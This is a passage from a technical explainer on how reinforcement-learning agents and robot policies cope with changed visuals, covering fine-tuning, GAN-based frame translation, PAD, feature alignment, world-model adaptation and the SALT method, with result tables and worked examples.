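E_s[ D_KL(π_old(s) ‖ π(s)) ],

which grows as the action probabilities of the current policy π depart from those of the original policy π_old in those situations. The robot then completed all four tasks 80 percent of the time. Keeping old experience in the replay buffer helped too. This differs from the simulated blocks, where old data slowed recovery, perhaps because the blocks gave the robot practice at the whole new task from the beginning. The four-task robot could practise its old skills only after completing the first two tasks.

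This experiment isolates forgetting, but it changed the tasks, not the appearance. Something similar could happen in Breakout, where an agent that keeps losing the ball sees only the opening of the game and may forget how to play the later stages. Gamrian and Goldberg did not report testing the fine-tuned agents on the original background, which would have shown whether they could still play there. In the grid world, forgetting does not explain the failure, because the agents played well again as soon as the old colours returned.

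Long training can also cause loss of plasticity, where a network becomes less able to learn anything new, for instance because many of its units no longer respond to any input. None of these experiments isolates this effect, but the grasping robot showed little sign of it when Julian and colleagues fine-tuned it on five changes in succession. On the third change, the checkerboard, it reached 86 percent, close to the 90 percent it reached when the checkerboard was the only change.

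To test for loss of plasticity in Breakout, one could train a fresh network to copy the old agent's action probabilities on the original background, then fine-tune both networks on the new background. As long as the copy also behaves like the old agent on the new background, both would start fine-tuning with the same action preferences and amount of exploration. If the copy recovered faster, the old network's slow recovery would probably be due to its long training.

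## Adaptation without reward

A deployed robot often gets no reward, so it can't fine-tune as the agents in the previous section did. It still receives new images and observes the effects of its own actions. Some methods use this experience to redraw the image before it reaches the policy, while others use it to update the encoder or a model that predicts what will happen next. If one of these methods works, that gives some evidence of which part of the agent failed.

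### Redrawing the new game in the old style

Gamrian and Goldberg kept their Breakout agent's weights fixed and changed its input. They trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) to redraw each frame of the altered game as a frame of the original. A GAN trains a generator to make images that a discriminator, trained alongside it, cannot distinguish from real ones. The agent then acts according to π(a | G(o)), where o is the altered frame and G is the generator.

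The researchers ran an untrained agent in both versions of the game and collected a separate set of images from each, because they had no pairs of frames with the ball and bricks in the same places. They trained G together with a second generator, F, which translates in the opposite direction, and required F(G(o)) to be close to o. This condition, called cycle consistency, discourages G from leaving out the ball, because F would then lack the information needed to put it back in the right place.

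Cycle consistency does not guarantee a correct translation. In the toy platform game, where a gap has turned from black to light grey and the ground is still white, G should map grey to black and leave white unchanged. But G could also map grey to white and white to black, and F could still reverse the mapping. If gaps and ground were equally common in both sets of images, the discriminator could not detect the swap, and the agent would jump on solid ground and run into gaps. Unequal frequencies would help because the swapped mapping would then produce too many or too few black frames.

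In Breakout, the translation worked well. Without it, the agent scored at most 3 points in any altered version.

| Added shape | Score with translation | GAN training iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | 362 | 260,000 |
| Moving square | 300 | 384,000 |
| Green lines | 300 | 288,000 |
| Diagonals | 338 | 380,000 |

The same agent scored 302 in the original game. Each score comes from a single test game, so the differences may be due to chance.

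The policy's weights never changed, so it could not have lost its skill. The experiment also shows that the altered frames still contained what the agent needed, because the translator had no other information about where the ball and paddle were. The agent played well once the translator had converted the frames, so in this sense the failure was in perception rather than control. The result does not show whether the encoder no longer represented the ball or the later layers misinterpreted the encoder's features.

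Training the translator took 100,000 frames of each altered game, about 0.2 percent of the 43 million frames in the agent's original training, plus hundreds of thousands of GAN updates. The method also used some reward. GAN training is unstable, so Gamrian and Goldberg let the agent play with different versions of the translator and kept the one with the highest game score. In Road Fighter, they tested a version every 10,000 iterations for up to 500,000 iterations, which added about 150,000 frames of play to the 100,000 collected for training. Choosing the best of many games makes the reported scores somewhat optimistic.

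In the translated frames, the ball was sometimes missing, and some bricks disappeared or looked smudged. The Breakout agent's recurrent network, which carries information from one frame to the next, may have helped it when the ball vanished briefly. Colour errors did more harm in Road Fighter, where the translator drew cars of different colours in red, including bonus cars worth 1,000 points each, and the agent avoided them.

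### Updating the encoder at every step

Policy adaptation during deployment (PAD), which Hansen and colleagues proposed in 2020, changes the encoder instead of the image. The network has one encoder e and two sets of later layers. The action layers choose what to do, and a prediction head h estimates which action the agent took between two successive images. Its loss is

L = ‖a_t − h(e(o_t), e(o_{t+1}))‖².

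The agent always knows its own actions, so it can compute this loss without reward. During training, the researchers minimised the reinforcement-learning loss plus a multiple of L, so both sets of layers learned to use the same features. After deployment, the agent repeats four steps:

1. It acts and receives a new image.
2. The encoder processes the previous image and the new one, and the head predicts the action.
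3. One gradient step on L updates the encoder and the head.
4. The updated encoder processes the new image again, and the unchanged action layers choose the next action.

Each update uses 32 random crops of only the latest observation. Hansen and colleagues avoided the opposite task, predicting the next features from the action, because an encoder that gave every image the same features would solve it perfectly. For a maze game, they instead trained the head to identify whether an image had been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees.

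The next table gives average returns on the nine DeepMind Control tasks in random colours. Both agents learned the prediction task in training, but only one kept updating afterwards. Returns fell in the new colours, and the last column shows how much of that loss the updates recovered.

| Task | Training colours | New colours, no updates | New colours, PAD | Loss regained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
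| Finger, spin | 928 | 757 | 803 | 27 |
| Walker, stand | 966 | 743 | 797 | 24 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 919 | 471 | 563 | 21 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 849 | 585 | 630 | 17 |
| Cheetah, run | 384 | 121 | 159 | 14 |
| Walker, walk | 911 | 406 | 468 | 12 |
| Finger, turn | 462 | 283 | 304 | 12 |
| Cartpole, balance | 982 | 835 | 848 | 9 |
| Reacher | 390 | 201 | 214 | 7 |

PAD raised scores on every task but recovered at most 27 percent of the lost performance. The gains of 13 points on pole balancing and reaching are within the variation between seeds. On the running task, the adapted agent still scored below the blind agent's 264.

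Hansen and colleagues plotted the improvement over time but did not report how many steps it took. The improvement grew during the episode, and their test with episodes ten times the usual length gives a rough idea of how long the walker needed. The walker's return in that test was 5,505 with updates and 3,830 without. If the first tenth went like a normal episode, the updates added about 60 points there and about 180 in each later tenth. Most of the walker's gain therefore came after its first 1,000 simulator steps. Pole balancing gained nothing in this test, scoring 7,670 with updates and 7,746 without.

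The gains depend on accumulating the updates. Discarding each update after one step gave an average return of 497 over the nine tasks, compared with 489 without updates and 532 with ordinary PAD. On walking, fine-tuning with reward on ten recorded episodes scored 489, while PAD scored 468 with no recorded episodes.

On the real robot arm under disco lights, updates raised the success rate at pushing the cube from 72 to 84 percent, a difference of three successes with 25 attempts each.

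### When the updates do nothing or do harm

Updates based on predicting actions made the maze agent much worse. With new lighting, its return fell from 239 without updates to −460 with them, and with a new ceiling from 166 to −508. It also fell in the unchanged maze, from 585 to −416, so the updates themselves caused the drop. Updates based on the rotation task raised the return from −84 to 312 with new lighting and from 128 to 281 with a new ceiling. In DeepMind Control, action prediction worked better than rotation, which helped on only four of the nine tasks. Poor results can therefore come from an unsuitable prediction task rather than from adaptation in general.

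A linear example shows another limit. Suppose an agent should return to position zero, and each action a changes its position x by exactly a. Its encoder outputs z = gx + k, its action layer chooses a = −z, and its prediction head estimates the last action as z_{t+1} − z_t. In the training colours, g = 1 and k = 0, so the agent reaches zero in one move and predicts every action correctly.

If a new colour halves g, the head predicts half of each action. Reducing the loss, (1 − g)²a², moves g back towards 1. With actions of size 1 and a step size of 0.05, the error in g shrinks by a tenth at each step, so 22 steps remove nine tenths of it. But if the new colour changes k from 0 to 2, the change cancels in z_{t+1} − z_t, so every prediction stays correct and the encoder gets no gradient. Adaptation therefore never corrects the agent, which continues to stop at x = −2.

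If the head is trained too, it does part of the correction. Suppose it multiplies the difference by a weight that starts at 1. With very small steps, g then rises only from 0.5 to 0.83, because the head's weight also rises and the prediction becomes correct before g has fully recovered. Freezing the head would prevent this, but it hardly changed the results on the three tasks where Hansen and colleagues tried it. Real encoders are nonlinear, so this example shows only that the prediction can be correct while the action is wrong.

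In their study of visual attention, Wang and colleagues tested PAD on a simulated robot arm that opens or closes a drawer. The arm trained on a surface with a grid pattern and was then tested on a black surface and on five with textures from photographs, which changed both colour and pattern. Averaged over the six new surfaces, success at opening the drawer was 30 percent with ordinary SAC and 49 percent with PAD, while success at closing it was about 13 percent with both. PAD did not help on plain black, the change closest to a pure recolouring. Success at opening was 95 percent with both methods, and success at closing fell from 75 percent with SAC to 64 percent with PAD.

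Wang and colleagues attribute PAD's failures to a mismatch between the updated encoder and the frozen action layers. This is plausible, but the scores don't establish it. On blanket, fabric and marble, the SAC agent also failed every attempt to close the drawer, so the updates didn't cause those failures. The handle is hidden by the gripper in this task, and the agent has to infer where it is. One could test for a mismatch by training new action layers on the adapted encoder's features. If the arm then closed the drawer, the features would still contain enough information for the task.

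### Joining an encoder to another controller

Mismatched features also arise when the encoder and the controller (the action layers) come from different agents. Suppose one *Car Racing* agent learned on green grass and another on red. Both encoders may represent the track's bends equally well but use different coordinates. If the red-grass controller receives features from the green-grass encoder, it may steer the wrong way.

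One remedy is to describe each image by its similarity to a fixed set of reference images, called anchors. If e(o) is the feature vector of image o, and o₁, …, o_k are the anchors, the relative representation of o is the list of cosines

r_i(o) = e(o)·e(o_i) / (‖e(o)‖ ‖e(o_i)‖).

Each anchor shows the same latent state in both colours. If the second encoder's features are a rotated and rescaled copy of the first's, so that e′(o′) = cRe(o) with c > 0 and RᵀR = I, the cosines are identical. Rotation preserves dot products, since (Rx)·(Ry) = xᵀRᵀRy = x·y, and c cancels. A controller trained on these cosines can then work with either encoder.

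The other remedy, semantic alignment, fits a translation between the two sets of features and needs no retraining of the controller. Let the columns of X hold the first encoder's features for the anchors and those of Y the second encoder's, after subtracting the mean of each set and matching their scales. One then looks for the rotation or reflection R that minimises

‖RX − Y‖².

Because R preserves lengths, this is the same as maximising the trace of RXYᵀ. The best choice is R = UVᵀ, where U and V come from the singular value decomposition YXᵀ = UΣVᵀ. In this decomposition, U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries.

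For example, leave out the centring and suppose that the green-grass encoder represents a straight road as (1, 0) and a left bend as (0, 1), while the red-grass encoder uses (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The best R is a quarter turn:

| View | Green-grass features | After the quarter turn | Cosines with the two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1, 0 |
| Left bend | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0, 1 |
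| Gentle left bend | (0.6, 0.8) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.6, 0.8 |

The gentle bend was not an anchor, but the red-grass controller receives the features it would expect for it.

Joining agents this way requires no reward, but someone must already have trained an encoder for the new colour. Reusing encoders and controllers reduces the training needed. For example, four agents could supply encoders for four colours and controllers for three driving tasks, which gives 12 combinations. Collecting the anchors is easy in a deterministic simulator, where replaying the same actions from the same start produces the same states in another colour, but it is much harder on a real road.

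The same calculation could help locate the fault in a single agent. One could pass matching frames in the old and new colours through its encoder and fit a mapping between the two sets of features. Subtracting the means would undo a uniform shift like the one in the earlier linear example. If this restored the agent's performance, it would confirm a decision error, because no mapping could recover information that the encoder had lost. A failed alignment is harder to interpret, because the features may still contain all the information in an arrangement that no rotation can undo.

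### World models in new colours

Newer methods differ in how they judge the agent's progress towards its goal. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes its approach from methods that use learned estimates of progress. These estimates can replace the missing reward, but if they come from camera images, a new colour could disrupt both them and the policy.

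*Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction* (Mete, Kalathil and Kumar, 2026) uses no reward and no learned progress signal. Like TD-MPC2, its agents plan ahead with an encoder and a predictor of future features, together called a world model. The agent receives an image of the goal, predicts the outcomes of 200 action sequences, and starts carrying out the one it expects to bring its features closest to those of the goal image. It plans again after every five simulator steps, up to 30 times.

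An existing method, AdaJEPA, updates the model after each plan to predict the last five observed changes more accurately. Mete and colleagues added a second term, giving the loss

L = L_pred + α·L_plan,

where L_pred is the prediction error, L_plan is the average distance between the imagined outcomes and the goal, and α sets the weight of the second term. Minimising L_plan makes the model more optimistic about reaching the goal. The agent then either succeeds or observes that its prediction was wrong, and the next update corrects it. Without this term, the model learns only about actions the agent happens to choose and can stay wrong about the ones that would work.

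They tested both methods on PushT, where the agent has to push a block into position. In three separate tests, they turned the agent, the anchor or the block red.

| Condition | Frozen model, success (%) | Prediction only (%) | Prediction and goal distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 68.4 | 81.6 | 91.6 |
| Average of three recolourings | 38.1 | 40.8 | 55.2 |

The full method, which uses both terms, raised success over the frozen model by 17 points on the recoloured scenes and by 23 points in the original colours, so the gap between the two conditions grew from 30 to 36 points. Much of the improvement must therefore come from better planning in general, not from repairing the effects of colour.

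The tests that recoloured only one object are more informative. With a red agent, the full method raised success from 53.6 to 85.6 percent, close to the 91.6 percent it reached in the original colours. The method updated only the predictor, so the frozen encoder must have kept most of the information needed to plan. With a red block, success rose only from 16 to 18 percent, and updating part of the encoder as well did not help. The encoder may have lost track of the block, or 30 updates may have been too few. The model returns to its original weights after each task, so it has at most 150 simulator steps to adapt.

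Adaptation gave mixed results when the hue of the whole image changed. On PushT, the full method raised success from 43 to 60 percent with the same type of model and from 44 to 52 percent with another. In a navigation task, it lowered success from about 65 to 62 percent, and it also slightly lowered success in the original colours. A PushT model that used DINOv2 succeeded 76.7 percent of the time both with and without the hue change before any updates, so there was no loss for adaptation to recover.

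### Robots disrupted in the middle of a task

Lee and colleagues studied vision-language-action policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Such a policy typically plans a short sequence of actions, carries out the first part and then plans again. The unused part of the old plan covers the same moments as the beginning of the new one. If the picture changes between the two plans, the old one is still based on the picture from before the change.

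The SALT method uses the leftover part of the policy's previous plan as a training target. When the image features change by more than a set threshold, SALT takes five gradient steps that bring the policy's actions on the disrupted image closer to this target. The updated policy then plans again, and the leftover part of the new plan becomes the next target. SALT uses neither a reward nor a progress estimate.

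The simulated tests used four kinds of blur and one kind of fog, each starting partway through the task. These are shifts in appearance rather than colour, and blur can remove information that recolouring would leave intact.

| Policy | Clean images, frozen (%) | Disrupted, frozen (%) | Disrupted, SALT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 71.5 | 43.9 | 53.2 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 81.5 | 58.7 | 66.0 |

Both policies regained about a third of the success they had lost. The benefit depends on the quality of the target. Training SmolVLA on its own current predictions left it at 42.9 percent, slightly worse than no adaptation, and shifting the leftover plan by just four actions also removed the benefit. Even when its target was the plan it would have made from a clean image, SmolVLA reached only 56.9 percent. Better targets alone would therefore add little to SALT, and most of the remaining loss must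 have another cause, such as the missing detail or the small set of weights that SALT updates.

As with PAD, the corrections have to accumulate. Resetting the weights before each new plan reduced success to 45 percent. On a real robot, SALT raised the average share of each task completed from 0.51 to 0.62 when the researchers switched off the lights or covered a camera with mesh. In the dark, no method made meaningful progress at stacking blocks.

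SALT brought almost no benefit when the disruption was present from the first image, because the policy had never made a plan from a clean view. A robot that starts work in a repainted room doesn't get a clean view either, nor do the agents in most of the colour tests described earlier. PAD and the world-model updates don't need a clean view first, since they learn from the effects of actions taken in the new conditions.
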